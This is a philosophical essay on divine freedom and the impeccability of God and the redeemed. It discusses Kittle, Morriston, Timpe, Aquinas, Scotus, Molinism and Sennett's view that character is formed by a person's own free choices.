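Kittle replies that Couenhoven has described a flourishing life rather than a free one. He compares two people. A woman has sensible thoughts about her future, desires what is good and finds herself doing it, but she experiences all this as happening to her. A man is ruining his life, but he directs his own attention, looks for more information and makes decisions. She is living as she should, but he is the one in control. Water is free to flow down a channel if nothing blocks it, even though it doesn't control where it goes. Similarly, Kittle says, God might be free to live a perfect life without having the control that would make him responsible for it.

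Couenhoven takes his account of responsibility from the philosopher Angela Smith, who holds that people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgements about what matters, even if they never chose it. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday, for example, is responsible because forgetting shows that the birthday did not matter enough to them. Couenhoven says that God's unchanging love likewise expresses how God sees things. Kittle finds this incomplete because Smith does not explain what makes such judgements something a person does rather than something that happens in them. The objection is fair, but choice-based theories face it too, since a decision could also simply happen in someone.

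Kittle argues against Timpe with two cases in which something internal makes a person's action inevitable. Klara is a kleptomaniac whose condition arose by chance through processes inside her, and at times it makes stealing inevitable. Libertarians would not hold her responsible for these thefts, even though nothing outside her caused the condition. Colin acquired in the same way a trait that sometimes makes it inevitable that he will pick up the phone and give money to charity. We might be glad that he does, but Kittle says we wouldn't morally praise him. God's character also makes his good actions inevitable, and God did not control having that character. Kittle concludes that God would be just as unfree as Colin, and that Timpe's account of God's freedom is really compatibilist.

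Kittle describes Colin in a way that makes the conclusion easy to accept. A psychological state comes over him and he reaches for the phone, as Klara reaches for someone's purse. If he gave because he had come to see how badly other people needed the money, many of us would praise him even if we knew he could no longer ignore their need. Kittle would say this makes no difference, because Colin still did not control coming to see this. But people rarely control what they find convincing, and we don't usually think this makes them unfree when they act on it. Kittle's charge that Timpe is a compatibilist about God is harder to answer. Timpe can say that the past, the laws of nature and other agents do not determine God, but he allows that God's character may determine everything God does.

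If freedom requires alternatives, then whenever only one action would be right or best, either God does not take it freely or he could act otherwise. Rowe accepts the first conclusion because he thinks God necessarily takes the best course. Frances Howard-Snyder (2017), in *Divine Freedom*, accepts the second. She argues that freedom to do right or wrong is a great good, so God has it. He can therefore do wrong, or at least something worse than the best he can do, and so is not essentially morally perfect. Such a God might never do wrong, but his nature would not guarantee it. Kittle tries to avoid both conclusions by proposing that God chooses among options that are all compatible with his goodness. If this works, God is free in choosing which good thing to do, but not in refraining from evil.

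### Bonnie Chance

Morriston's best-known challenge to sourcehood starts from an imagined person rather than from alternatives. In a 2006 paper, he describes Bonnie Chance, a finite person who comes into existence by pure chance. No one gives her a character, but she is by nature unable to choose an option when she recognises that another would be better. Since nothing outside Bonnie determines her conduct, she seems to meet the condition that is supposed to make God free. Morriston thinks she is obviously not free, because she is simply "stuck" with her nature, and her nature, rather than Bonnie herself, is responsible for her good behaviour. He draws the same conclusion about God, who did not choose his nature either.

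Nobody could actually come into existence this way, but that doesn't affect the argument. The example of Bonnie separates having no outside cause from having control over what one is like, two things that always go together in God.

Some theologians reply that God, unlike Bonnie, is identical with his nature, so his nature cannot be something other than God that controls him. This is part of the doctrine of divine simplicity, which holds that God has no parts, so his goodness, his power and God himself are the same thing. Morriston grants that simplicity would solve the problem if it were coherent. But the doctrine raises another problem, about God's freedom. If God's will is also identical with his unchanging nature, it is hard to see how he could have willed anything else, such as to create no world.

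Talbott doesn't think divine simplicity is needed. He distinguishes two senses of "nature". In the everyday sense, a person's nature is her character, the habits and dispositions that can influence what she does. In the other sense, a thing's nature is its essence, the set of properties it could not exist without. Talbott regards a set of properties as an abstract object, like a number, and abstract objects don't cause anything. God's nature is an essence, so it cannot make him do anything. If by "God's nature" we mean instead the living reality that has this essence, we are talking about God himself.

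Talbott is right that God's essence doesn't causally compel him, but Morriston can restate his objection without appealing to causes. A triangle's essence doesn't cause it to have three sides, yet having three sides is not up to the triangle. If God cannot be other than good, then his goodness is not up to him, whether or not anything causes it. Talbott would answer that God's actions are still up to him in the sense that matters, because they follow from his own judgement of what is best.

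That answer applies to Bonnie as well, and Talbott accepts this. He asks who "Bonnie herself" could be if we separate her from all her traits, desires and attitudes. A subject with no character doesn't act, freely or otherwise. If Bonnie is a rational person with sound judgement, then she acts freely on her own judgement, however she came to exist. Morriston told Talbott in correspondence that her judgement is only the immediate explanation of what she does, not the ultimate one. Talbott replied that nothing explains her coming to exist, so there is no further explanation to find. This reply isn't quite convincing, because nothing but chance explains Klara's kleptomania, and we still explain her thefts by it and don't blame her for them. The relevant difference is that Bonnie acts on good reasons. Anyone willing to call Bonnie free on that ground can say the same about God.

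Thomas Morris and Christopher Menzel suggested a bolder reply, that God causes his own nature. They believed that God's thinking produces all necessary abstract objects, such as numbers, truths and properties, including the properties that make up his own nature. If so, his nature is not imposed on him. Morriston objected that God would need a nature that made him able to create before he could create anything. Michael Bergmann and Jan Cover similarly object that God would have to use causal power to give himself causal power. Rowe argued that even if the idea were coherent, it would not make God free, because he would have had no choice about which nature to cause. Rowe's objection matters only if freedom requires choice, but the circularity is a serious problem either way.

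### Credit, thanks and admiration

Someone who finds Bonnie unfree will probably also hesitate to praise her. In *On Perfect Goodness*, Keller uses this hesitation to argue that no being can be perfectly good. Suppose two agents both do the best thing available and know it is the best, but one does it necessarily and the other freely. Keller thinks the free agent deserves more praise. A perfectly good being necessarily always does the best thing, so a woman who freely does the best she can is morally superior to God with respect to that action. But no one can be morally superior to a perfectly good being, so Keller concludes that the idea of perfect goodness is incoherent.

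Keller says, admitting that he exaggerates, that on this conception God can no more choose among what might otherwise count as options than a rock can. But unlike the rock, or Anselm's falling stone, God knows how his actions will affect others and acts because of those effects. That is much of what we look for when we judge whether a person is good.

Keller has a better argument in his discussion of temptation. He imagines a woman who finds murder so abhorrent that she could not commit it and a man without such scruples. When provoked, the man is strongly tempted to kill but resists. Keller says that she has the better character but that his resistance deserves more credit on this occasion. God is never tempted, so he can never earn that kind of credit. He also cannot take credit for having worked on his character, as someone who had overcome a violent temper might.

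All this seems true, but it supports Keller's conclusion only if perfect goodness includes every kind of credit a person can earn. A recovering gambler deserves credit for walking past a betting shop, and a man who never cared for gambling doesn't. It would be strange to say that lacking that credit makes the second man less good, or that he should take up gambling so that he can earn credit for quitting. Keller considers a similar objection about a husband whom no one could tempt to be unfaithful. He answers that we can admire a trait, such as inborn beauty or strength, without giving the person credit for it, and he thinks God's goodness is a trait of this kind.

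The distinction between admiring a trait and praising the person who has it is useful, but beauty is a poor comparison for goodness. A woman can be beautiful while she is asleep, but to be merciful she has to care about people and respond to their suffering. So her mercy is not just something she has, like brown eyes. Senor says that God deserves praise for being fair, merciful and loving even if he isn't acting freely when he treats us well. Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century New England theologian, went further and held that virtue can be both necessary and fully deserving of praise.

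Thanks are easier to justify than moral credit. Senor imagines an aunt who often sends you generous presents because she cares about you. Given her upbringing and strong religious convictions, she cannot really resist sending them. He says it would still be right, and even your duty, to thank her. This seems correct, because we thank people for meaning to do us good, and it would be absurd to withhold thanks until you knew whether she could have chosen not to send the presents. But the example doesn't show that she deserves the credit we would give a poorer and less generous aunt who had to struggle to make herself buy a present.

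Rowe, by contrast, argued in 2004 that it makes no sense to thank God for creating us unless God could have done otherwise. Howard-Snyder also holds that anyone who deserves thanks and praise "could have acted differently". Bergmann and Cover, whom Rowe answered in *Response to: Divine Responsibility without Divine Freedom* (2010), make a stronger claim than Senor's. They say that God can be responsible for what he does, and therefore deserve thanks for it, even if he is not free. They also say that freedom and responsibility are both incompatible with causal determinism. These claims are consistent as long as God's nature does not causally determine him, even though it rules out his acting otherwise.

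The dispute is partly about words. If free will is the control that responsibility requires, nobody can be responsible without it, except perhaps for something that traces back to an earlier free choice. Bergmann and Cover use "freedom" for something more demanding, and a sourcehood theorist could describe the same God as free. Timpe similarly says that his account of God's freedom removes their main reason for being willing to give up the claim that God is free.

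Rowe grants in his reply that it makes sense for believers to be thankful *that* God exists. A farmer can be thankful that it rained without thanking the rain. But the aunt, unlike the rain, knows her nephew and wants him to have the present. Believers say the same about God and creation, so there is good reason to think they can thank him and not merely be thankful that he exists. They can also admire his goodness for its own sake. Whether he deserves moral credit for it depends on whether he is responsible for being good, and the case that he is has to rest mainly on his being uncaused.

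### Nothing else made God good

Morriston (2000), in *What is so good about moral freedom?*, considers how a Christian might argue that the absence of an outside cause matters. He thinks the most promising strategy is to say that human beings must have a choice between good and evil to be responsible but God need not, because human beings get their natures from something else and God does not. Morriston tests this with two groups of finite persons, the alphas and the betas, who are all unable by nature to choose evil. Something outside the alphas, such as a good upbringing or a kind God, made them this way. The betas, like Bonnie, just happened to come into existence. He says it would be absurd to praise the betas for their good deeds but not the alphas.

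Timpe agrees that we should judge the two groups alike, but he thinks that neither group is made up of moral agents. His view implies that having no maker cannot be all that makes God free, because the betas have no maker either. The betas, however, are kind by luck. The same accident could have produced cruel people, and a beta who understood this could hardly take pride in having turned out well. God's goodness isn't a matter of luck, because he exists necessarily and could not have been anything but good.

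This difference helps if the problem with Bonnie and the betas is that their goodness is an accident, but not if it is Kittle's worry that they have no control over it. God has no more control over his essential goodness than they have over theirs. A theologian who thinks freedom means acting on one's own judgement, without outside causes or luck, can consistently say that God is perfectly free and deserves credit for what he does. One who thinks freedom means control over which of several things will happen can say this only about God's choices among good options.

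The defence that God has no maker works only for God. Talbott briefly considers Suzie Determined, a perfectly rational woman whose existence and nature both have sufficient causes outside her. He is inclined to call her free if her own reasoning controls what she does, but he doubts that real reasoning is possible in a world where earlier causes fix every thought. A similar question arises about the redeemed, who owe God their existence, the grace that changed them and their place in heaven. If they can no longer sin, something other than themselves has at least helped to cause this.

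## The redeemed: unable to sin from within, or kept from sinning by God

The medieval theologians agreed that the redeemed owe their inability to sin to God, but they disagreed about how God causes it. Thomas Aquinas thought that God lets the redeemed see him, and that someone who sees God cannot want to sin. John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan of the next generation, thought that the redeemed keep the power to sin even when they see God, and that God prevents them from using it. On Aquinas's view, God is like a mother who keeps her son off a frozen pond by showing him how thin the ice is. On Scotus's view, God is like a mother who holds her son's hand. The boy stays off the ice in both cases, but he does so because of something he understands only in the first.

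### How seeing God rules out sin

Aquinas discussed free will and impeccability in five works between about 1254 and 1271, going by the dates in Church Life Journal's *Surnaturel*. His explanation in the *Summa Theologiae* starts from what people want in this life. In the question *The will*, he argues that everyone necessarily wants to be happy, though people choose how to pursue happiness. A woman may study to get a job, and want the job to support her children, but it would make little sense to ask her what she wants happiness for. Aquinas calls happiness the "last end" because we want other things for its sake.

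People who sin are also pursuing something that seems good to them. In *Free Choice*, part of his earlier work *On Truth*, Aquinas explains that wanting happiness in general does not settle where a person looks for it, so he can sin by looking for it in sensual pleasure. *The malice of the angels with regard to sin*, another question of the *Summa*, explains more fully how this happens. An adulterer may know that adultery is wrong, but passion or habit makes this particular pleasure seem good to pursue now. Other sinners choose something that really is good but ignore the rule that governs it, like a man who prays without regard to the order the Church has laid down. He need not believe anything false to sin this way, only fail to consider something he should have considered. Aquinas thinks the devil sinned like this, by wanting to reach through his own power a happiness that only God's grace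 could give him.

In this life, nobody can see that God is the only source of complete happiness. Echavarría (2018), in *Aquinas on divine impeccability, omnipotence, and free will*, explains that a created will has to choose between particular goods without directly seeing how they are connected with absolute goodness, so it can reject any of them. It can even reject God. For example, a tired man on a Sunday morning may think of God mainly as the reason he has to get out of bed.

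The redeemed do see the connection. Aquinas gives the argument for angels in *Whether a beatified angel can sin?*, where "beatified" means enjoying the vision of God. God is goodness itself, so an angel who sees God is related to him as the rest of us are related to goodness in general. None of us can reject something because it is good, and everything we do is in pursuit of something that seems good. An angel who sees God therefore does everything with God as his aim, and so cannot sin. Aquinas applies the same reasoning to human beings in *Whether rectitude of the will is necessary for happiness?*. The redeemed love whatever they love in subordination to God, which is what makes a will right.

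He supports the argument by comparing the will with the mind. We cannot help accepting certain first principles, such as that a statement and its denial are not both true. We can doubt a theorem that follows from these principles, for example that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but only until we understand the proof. In the same way, a person can accept or reject God until she sees that her happiness necessarily depends on him.

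The comparison also allows for choice. A mathematician can use the same axioms to prove many different theorems, but can reach a conclusion that contradicts them only by making a mistake. Aquinas says the will is likewise free to choose among many ways of serving its end, and that choosing against the end is a defect in its freedom. He concludes that angels who cannot sin have greater liberty than we do.

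One might object that people often do what they know to be worse, as when a smoker follows every step of the argument against smoking and then lights a cigarette. Aquinas allows for this in his example of the adulterer, whose passion interferes with his judgement about what to do now. He expects passion to lose this power in heaven. He says the resurrected bodies of the redeemed will be wholly subject to the spirit, and the soul's happiness will overflow into them.

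The devil is a harder case, because neither passion nor a false belief caused him to sin. If he could fail to consider what he knew, perhaps one of the redeemed could too. Aquinas can answer that the devil had not yet seen God. A person can fail to consider a belief while she thinks about something else, but the redeemed are looking at God, so they would have to stop looking at him before they could overlook him.

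In *Whether happiness once had can be lost?*, Aquinas argues that the redeemed cannot want to stop seeing God. People who want to give up a good thing either hope for something better or find some part of it tiresome. But God is the source of every good, so there is nothing better to hope for, and seeing him has no unpleasant side. On earth, illness can make people forget what they once understood, and other business can keep them from thinking about it. Aquinas argues that nothing similar can happen in heaven. God would take the vision away only as a punishment, those who see him do nothing to deserve one, and no one else has the power to separate them from him.

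In the same article Aquinas answers Origen much as Augustine did, by arguing that the redeemed must be certain of keeping their happiness. He adds that this certainty must be correct, because a false belief is itself bad for a mind to have, and perfect happiness excludes everything bad. He relies on the vision itself to show that the redeemed cannot fall, and not merely that they never will.

### Why no creature has this by nature

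Aquinas says that any rational creature can sin by its own nature, and that a creature unable to sin has that inability as a gift of grace. He compares the will to the hand of a craftsman engraving wood. If the hand were itself the standard of correct engraving, the craftsman could never engrave badly, but a real craftsman has to follow a separate standard, so his hand can slip. God's will is its own standard, while a creature's will is right only when it agrees with God's.

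*Free Choice* contains a different argument. Something acts without fail only if it has within itself the good that its action aims at, as a body that is always hot always gives off heat. Rational creatures aim at goodness in general, so one that was by nature unable to fail would have to contain the whole of goodness, and only God does. Aquinas considers the objection that God already makes creatures who cannot help wanting happiness, so he could make one who cannot help wanting everything that is good. He answers that the desire for happiness is general and leaves open which particular things the creature will pursue.

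This answer describes the rational creatures that exist, but it does not show that God could not create another kind with a more definite desire. Aquinas gives a better answer elsewhere in the same article. He says that a creature whose nature fixed its actions on some particular good would not be the master of what it does. He has in mind the stars and planets, which he believed never strayed from their courses. The vision of God does not restrict the redeemed in this way, because they see the whole of goodness and still decide how to act on it.

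Aquinas holds that a person needs a right will before she can see God, just as an arrow must already be on the right course if it is to hit the target. God therefore does not show himself to bad people in order to make them good. Aquinas thinks the will must also remain rightly directed to God once it has reached him. He answers the objection that a traveller no longer needs his ship after reaching port by saying that only the means of travel become unnecessary.

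Dante, whom Aquinas influenced deeply, describes such a will in the *Purgatorio*. Timpe (2018), in *'Upright, Whole, and Free'*, quotes the scene in which Dante's guide, the poet Virgil, tells him that his will is now upright, free and whole, and then leaves him. By then Dante has climbed through purgatory but has not yet entered heaven.

### Necessity without compulsion

Aquinas holds that the redeemed cannot help loving God, but that God does not force them to. He distinguishes several kinds of necessity. The angles of a triangle must add up to two right angles because of what a triangle is. A traveller who wants to cross the sea must take a ship because there is no other way across. A prisoner must stay where his guards are holding him. Only the prisoner is compelled, and only compulsion is incompatible with willing, because to compel something is to move it against its inclination, and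 an act of will is itself an inclination. The redeemed love God as necessarily as everyone wants to be happy, so nothing in them resists it.

Aquinas goes further in a passage of the *Summa contra Gentiles* that Pawl and Timpe quote. He writes that compulsion lessens the praise a good act deserves, but a necessity that comes from the person's own inclination increases it. Suppose one shopkeeper gives the correct change because an inspector is watching, and another does so because she is so honest that she couldn't bring herself to cheat a customer. Most of us would think better of the second, and we wouldn't change our minds if we learned that her honesty was even firmer than we had supposed. Aquinas regards the redeemed as the extreme case of such firmness.

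Pawl and Timpe also quote Aquinas's view in *On Evil* that the ability to do evil is incidental to free choice. Like Anselm, he thinks this ability is not part of freedom itself. In his view, creatures with free choice can do evil only because they are capable of failing.

However, Aquinas complicates his claim about praise in *The will*, where he says that we are masters of our actions because we can choose one thing or another, and that we choose the means to happiness but not happiness itself. We are therefore not masters of our desire for happiness. If the redeemed love God in the same way, they are not masters of that love either. A twentieth-century follower of Aquinas accepts this consequence in *Freedom And Impeccability*, a chapter on the freedom of Christ. He says that the redeemed are not free in loving the God they see, but remain free in other acts, such as praying at a certain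 time or for a certain person. Aquinas's claim about praise is easiest to defend for these acts. The love that motivates them may deserve admiration, but by Aquinas's own account of mastery, it is hard to give the redeemed credit for it.

The case for their freedom in such acts rests on Aquinas's remark that Christ's will is not fixed on any particular good, which he extends to the redeemed in *Whether there was free-will in Christ?*. They also don't have to hesitate in order to choose. God chooses without any doubt about what to do, and Aquinas thinks that doubt accompanies choice only in beings who lack knowledge. So a redeemed woman can freely decide to pray for her brother even if she never wondered whether to pray for someone else, though this leaves open how much such choices are worth.

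The position is harder to defend if God commands her to pray for her brother, because she cannot disobey. Followers of Aquinas have debated this problem mainly in the case of Christ, who could not sin and yet, they believe, freely obeyed his Father's command to die on the cross. Some sixteenth-century theologians avoided the problem by denying that the Father had commanded it. The Dominican Domingo Báñez answered them, since the Gospel of John seems to say that the Father did command it.

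*Freedom And Impeccability* replies that a command does not alter the act itself. Dying on the cross would save others, but it was also terrible, so it did not attract Christ's will irresistibly, the way the sight of God did. He could still see something good in not dying. The paper adds that failing to obey is not always disobedience, since a sleeping child isn't obeying anyone but isn't being disobedient.

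The example of the child does not help much, because she is excused by being asleep. Someone who is awake, knows what God has commanded and leaves it undone is disobeying. The reply shows that one of the redeemed could obey willingly and that the act itself would not overpower her will, but not that she could leave the act undone.

### Scotus and Ockham

Aquinas's argument establishes that someone who sees God would have no reason to turn away from him. To conclude that she cannot turn away, Aquinas must also assume that nobody can do so without a reason. Scotus does not accept this. He thinks the will determines itself, so no object, however good, can settle what it does. In his view, people cannot reject happiness as such, but they can refrain from willing it on a particular occasion, so someone who sees God could likewise refrain from loving him.

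Scotus therefore needs something other than the vision to explain why the redeemed never fall. In book 4, distinction 49 of the *Ordinatio*, his main theological work, he concludes that the redeemed keep their power to sin and that God prevents them from using it. William of Ockham, a later Franciscan who studied at Oxford, also explains their impeccability by God's action and not by any change that removes the power.

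In Anselm's terms, the redeemed as Scotus describes them have the power to sin, but they are still impeccable because they are never in a position to use it.

This account easily answers an objection that Aquinas raises against himself. Every created nature can fail, and God does not abolish a creature's nature by making it happy, so it seems that the redeemed could fail too. Aquinas replies that a creature can fail considered by itself, but not when it is perfectly united with God. Scotus can agree that the redeemed keep their natural power to fail. The *Catholic Encyclopedia* of 1910, which Pawl and Timpe quote, is closer to Aquinas. According to its article on heaven, the redeemed no longer have "the power of choosing to do evil actions".

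God's prevention is harder to explain. We usually prevent wrongdoing by stopping people from doing what they want. A locked door keeps a burglar out of the house, but he still wants to steal. God could not make the redeemed impeccable in this way, because a person who has decided to steal has already sinned. As Echavarría says in explaining Aquinas, someone who wills to sin already has a disordered will. So God would have to prevent the decision itself by acting on the will, presumably by keeping it in the love it already has. This is much less like physically restraining someone than the word "prevention" suggests.

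Whether God compels the redeemed when he keeps them from sinning depends on what they would otherwise do. If he strengthens a love they already have, he is not moving them against their inclination. But suppose a redeemed man would have turned away from God on some occasion had God not prevented it. It would be odd to praise the man for staying faithful then, although he might still deserve praise for the love he had when he entered heaven.

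Aquinas also thinks the redeemed depend on God's action, since he says divine power makes their happiness unchangeable. But in his account, God secures their obedience by letting them see and love him. Scotus thinks they could see and love God and still need him to keep them from sinning.

### Choosing the circumstances

A libertarian may prefer that God control the situations in which people choose, without acting on their wills. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, held that God knows, before deciding to create anything, what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. God might know, for example, that Anna would return a lost purse if she found it on Tuesday but would keep it if she found it on Friday, after losing her job. He does not make either of these true, but he can decide which day she finds the purse.

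Molinists call this "middle knowledge" because it comes between God's knowledge of necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic, and his knowledge of what will happen in the world he decides to create. Pawl and Timpe consider how a Molinist could use it to explain why the redeemed never sin. God would place the redeemed only in what Pawl and Timpe call "sin-free circumstances", in which he knows they would freely do nothing wrong. They would keep the libertarian freedom they had on earth.

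Timpe points out that this prevents sin in heaven but leaves the redeemed able to sin in at least one relevant sense. A Molinist can say that their sinning is incompatible with what God knows and how he has arranged things, but nothing about the redeemed themselves rules it out. It therefore seems more accurate to call them sinless than impeccable.

Pawl and Timpe's main objection is a dilemma. If the characters of the redeemed make it impossible for them to sin, God doesn't need to select their circumstances. If their characters don't make it impossible, Pawl and Timpe think the redeemed lack the moral perfection that Christians believe they will have. They illustrate this with a man named Smith who is prone to adultery. His wife knows exactly which situations would lead him to be unfaithful, or even to decide to be, and she keeps him out of all of them. She does the same for theft and every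 other sin. Smith will never do anything wrong while she is watching over him, but this doesn't make him a good man, just as staying away from the front doesn't make a coward brave.

This seems right about Smith. But Pawl and Timpe say that he is *prone* to adultery, whereas the dilemma concerns anyone *able* to sin. Augustine's Adam was able to sin even though God had made him upright. A man might be able to betray his wife and yet be so devoted to her that he would do it only after months of torture. If God makes sure that nobody tortures him, his fidelity still seems genuine.

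A Molinist could therefore say that the redeemed have excellent characters and that God spares them only the few extreme situations in which they would sin. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because God's selection makes a difference only for people who would sin in some situation, and the more situations he has to exclude, the more they resemble Smith. Timpe allows that a Molinist might find the demand for complete moral perfection excessive, and he sees no reason for such a Molinist to reject the solution.

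Timpe himself rejects it because he thinks Molinism is false. If it is only contingently true that Anna would return the purse on Tuesday, something should explain why it is true. Logic does not, because she could have kept the purse. God does not either, since Molinists say that such truths already hold when he decides what to create. Anna can hardly explain it, because she does not exist yet. Thomas Flint, a leading defender of Molinism, accepts that nobody causes these truths to be true, but he prefers to reply that nobody needs to. Timpe doubts that unexplained truths can support so much of God's plan for the world.

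Ordinary foreknowledge would not solve this problem for the Molinist. If God knew only what Anna will do, he would know that she will find the purse on Friday and keep it, but not what she would have done if she had found it on Tuesday. So he could not use his knowledge to choose a better day.

Pawl and Timpe favour explaining impeccability by character partly because it gives a principled reason why God does not protect people on earth in the same way. People whose characters exclude sin are safe in any situation, but most people on earth do not have such characters. A Molinist who appeals only to circumstances has to say that God could find enough safe situations for everyone in heaven but not for everyone here. That may be true, because what people would freely do is not up to God, but it would be a remarkable coincidence.

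### Protection from sin in Islam

Muslim theologians have a related idea, *ismah*, from an Arabic root that means to protect. They apply it to the prophets, and Shia Muslims also apply it to the imams, the leaders they regard as Muhammad's rightful successors. Sunni theologians disagree about how far the protection extends, and most allow that a prophet may sin by accident. A common Shia definition of ismah is the ability to avoid disobeying God despite having the power to disobey. This seems closer to Scotus's view than to Aquinas's, although it concerns people living on earth, not the redeemed in heaven.

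Shia scholars have explained the protection differently. Al-Mufid called it a gift that God gives someone because he knows they will not be disobedient. Molinists also appeal to God's knowledge, but they think God uses it to bring obedience about. Tabataba'i, a twentieth-century scholar, identified ismah with knowledge. He thought desire can overcome virtue in ordinary people because their knowledge is imperfect, but it never overcomes the knowledge that God gives the prophets. Aquinas gives a similar explanation of why the redeemed cannot sin, but Tabataba'i thought the prophets could still choose whether to sin.

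### Good character and good behaviour

If Smith's wife went away for a month, he would probably have an affair. Likewise, if God stopped selecting circumstances for the redeemed, those who had depended on his selection would sooner or later do something wrong. God's selection therefore explains only why they behave well. They may also be good people, but a Molinist needs something else to explain that.

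Scotus's redeemed would not necessarily sin if God stopped preventing them. They love God and might go on loving him as faithful people do on earth, so they are not like Smith. God's prevention explains why their good behaviour is permanent, but it does not explain why they love him, and their love is what explains why their characters are good.

For Aquinas, the redeemed cannot sin because they see what is good and love it above everything else. That is a large part of what we mean by calling someone good. They would become able to sin again if God hid himself, but while they see him, their good behaviour comes from what they understand and care about. A critic might reply that seeing God would make even a scoundrel behave well, so the good behaviour of the redeemed is no evidence of their character. Aquinas answers that no scoundrel ever sees God, because a person must first have a right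 will. The vision therefore secures a goodness that the redeemed already have, and whether they deserve credit for it depends largely on how they came to have it.

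## Unable to sin because of a character one has formed

Aquinas held that people need a right will before they can see God. Sennett (1999), in *Is There Freedom in Heaven?*, suggested that they might develop one by forming their characters through free choices on earth. Someone whose character became good enough would be unable to sin. On this view, the redeemed are like Joel, who had his spouse lock up the chocolates, in that their own earlier choices limit what they can do now, but they are restrained by their character rather than by a physical lock.

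Daniel Whedon, an American Methodist, had proposed something similar in 1864. He thought that our emotions, desires and beliefs arise automatically, but that we can train or restrain them by what we choose to do. Eventually they may become fixed on good or evil, by what he called a "self-superinduced necessity". Kittle quotes Whedon in *Heavenly freedom, derivative freedom, and the value of free choices* and notes that his view explains why the redeemed cannot sin and why they are partly responsible for that inability.

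### Teresa and the shelter's money

Pawl and Timpe illustrate Sennett's view with a woman named Teresa, who cannot bring herself to embezzle money from a homeless shelter to pay for a luxurious holiday. She sees no good reason to do it. When she was younger, she might have been open to the idea, and nothing then guaranteed that she would change.

Sennett defines four terms that help describe her case. They concern whether the laws of nature and the state of the world at some earlier time together entail an event, meaning that it could not then fail to happen.

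- An event is *remotely determined* if the laws and the state of the world at any earlier time, however early, entail it.
- An event is *proximately determined* if the laws and the state of the world at some time immediately before it entail it.
- An event is *remotely undetermined* if there is at least one past time at which the laws and the state of the world did not entail it.
- An event is *proximately undetermined* if there is no past time at which the laws and the state of the world entailed it.

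Suppose that on her fiftieth birthday Teresa learns the password to the shelter's bank account. The state of the world that morning, including her character, entails that she will not take the money, but the state of the world on her twentieth birthday did not entail this. Her restraint is therefore proximately determined but remotely undetermined. If determinism were true, no event could be both, because the state of the world long before Teresa's birth would already have entailed everything she did.

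According to Sennett, a person acts freely only if her action is undetermined or what determines it results from her own earlier free and undetermined choices. Teresa meets the second condition, so he counts her as free when she leaves the money alone. He calls his view a kind of compatibilism because it allows some determined actions to be free. The label is confusing, because he agrees with libertarians that nobody would be free if every event were remotely determined.

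Pawl and Timpe accept most of this, but they disagree with Sennett's claim that character determines everything the redeemed do. They think character leaves some choices among good options open.

### How a character rules out an act

Pawl and Timpe say that neither of them could will to torture an innocent child for five cents. They explain that character influences both what a person sees as a reason and how much weight she gives it. A greedier person might see even five cents as a reason to hurt someone, and a less sympathetic person might give too little weight to the child's pain.

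The same two effects explain how Teresa changed. If she were less just and less temperate, a luxurious holiday would seem a great good and the welfare of the poor would matter less to her. As her character improves, the reasons for stealing look weaker to her, until the theft seems so repugnant that she cannot will it. Pawl and Timpe think the redeemed are unable to will any sin for the same reason.

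The nickel example makes it believable that a person can be literally unable to will something, but it is a poor example of a character someone has formed for herself. Most people who could not torture a child for a nickel never could have done so, and they probably owe this more to their upbringing and ordinary sympathy than to their own decisions. Teresa is a better model for the redeemed because she was once open to stealing.

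The redeemed would also need a much more reliable character than the person in the nickel example. Someone who could never torture a child for five cents might still do it if a kidnapper threatened her own daughter. Henderson distinguishes narrow virtues, which people show only in familiar situations, from broad ones, which they show everywhere. A firefighter who is brave in burning buildings but afraid to contradict his boss has only narrow courage. Henderson thinks impeccability requires broad virtues that guarantee the right action, whereas ordinary virtues only make it likely.

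Michael Slote argues that nobody could have all the virtues perfectly, because some of them conflict. In his example, a friend who keeps getting into abusive relationships begs you to tell him why he is so unlucky. You have good reason to think an honest answer would hurt him without changing what he does, while a comforting answer would hide the truth. Slote thinks either answer would be ethically less than ideal.

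If he is right, even someone with the best possible character could face a situation where she cannot avoid all blame. This matters less for the redeemed than it might seem, because heaven presumably contains no abusive relationships, and a person who gives the best answer available to her has not obviously sinned.

### People who die with imperfect characters

Few people, if any, seem unable to sin by the time they die. In a passage that Pawl and Timpe quote, Yujin Nagasawa, Graham Oppy and Nick Trakakis object that it is implausible that anyone has ever died with a character that made evil choices logically impossible. They also find it implausible that anyone's character has ever resulted *solely* from her own free choices.

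The point about sole responsibility is surely true, but it is a weak objection. Even if Teresa's parents taught her to be honest, she can still deserve some credit for becoming as honest as she is. The claim that nobody dies unable to sin is a more serious problem. Sennett answers it by supposing that God supplies whatever a person's character still lacks when she dies. As Kittle explains, Sennett thinks God is entitled to do this because he is completing what she was trying to do herself, and because she implicitly consented by making at least a few choices that improved her character.

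However, God's help makes the character of the redeemed less the result of their own choices. A woman who had studied Portuguese for forty years and woke up one morning knowing the last few irregular verbs could still take credit for speaking it. A man who woke up fluent after two lessons could not, and his lessons would be weak evidence that he had consented to the change. Kittle likewise thinks the case for implicit consent is weak when a person has made little progress by the time she dies.

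Kittle also asks whether people can foresee what they will do in heaven. A person is usually responsible for the later results of a choice only if she could foresee them, a requirement philosophers call the epistemic condition. In one of his examples, Jennifer flosses every night because she wants flossing to become automatic. Once it does, she is responsible for flossing because that was her aim. But someone who prays and tries to be good in the hope of eternal life may have no idea what people do in heaven. To that extent, it is hard to trace her responsibility for what she does there to her choices on earth.

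This objection applies more to what the redeemed do than to what they avoid. A woman may not be able to imagine how people worship in heaven, but she knows what lying and cruelty are, and she can foresee that becoming more honest and kind will lead her to do less of both. Tracing can therefore explain why she deserves credit for not sinning more easily than it can explain why she deserves credit for the rest of her life in heaven.

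Pawl and Timpe answer the claim that nobody dies perfect by appealing to the kind of purgatory Dante describes, where people can continue to form their characters after death. Kittle thinks this also helps with the other two problems. People in purgatory do more to form their own characters, and because they are involved until the end, they learn more about how someone with a perfect character would behave.

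### Whether God finishes the work alone

*Heavenly Freedom and Two Models of Character Perfection* (Hartman, 2021) compares these answers in more detail. On the unilateral model, God alone perfects a person's character, presumably in an instant. On the cooperative model, she gradually improves it through her own free choices, with God's help, before death and probably also in purgatory. Hartman assumes that freedom in heaven is valuable and that God therefore has a reason to give everyone there as much of it as possible.

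Hartman tests the models with the case of Jenny, who has a bad character. Shortly before she dies, a friend tells her about Jesus, and she repents and puts her trust in him. Hartman stipulates that none of her earlier free choices contributed to the virtues she will have in heaven. If God then gives her a perfect character, that character seems to be entirely God's work, and it is hard to see how her earlier choices could give her derivative freedom.

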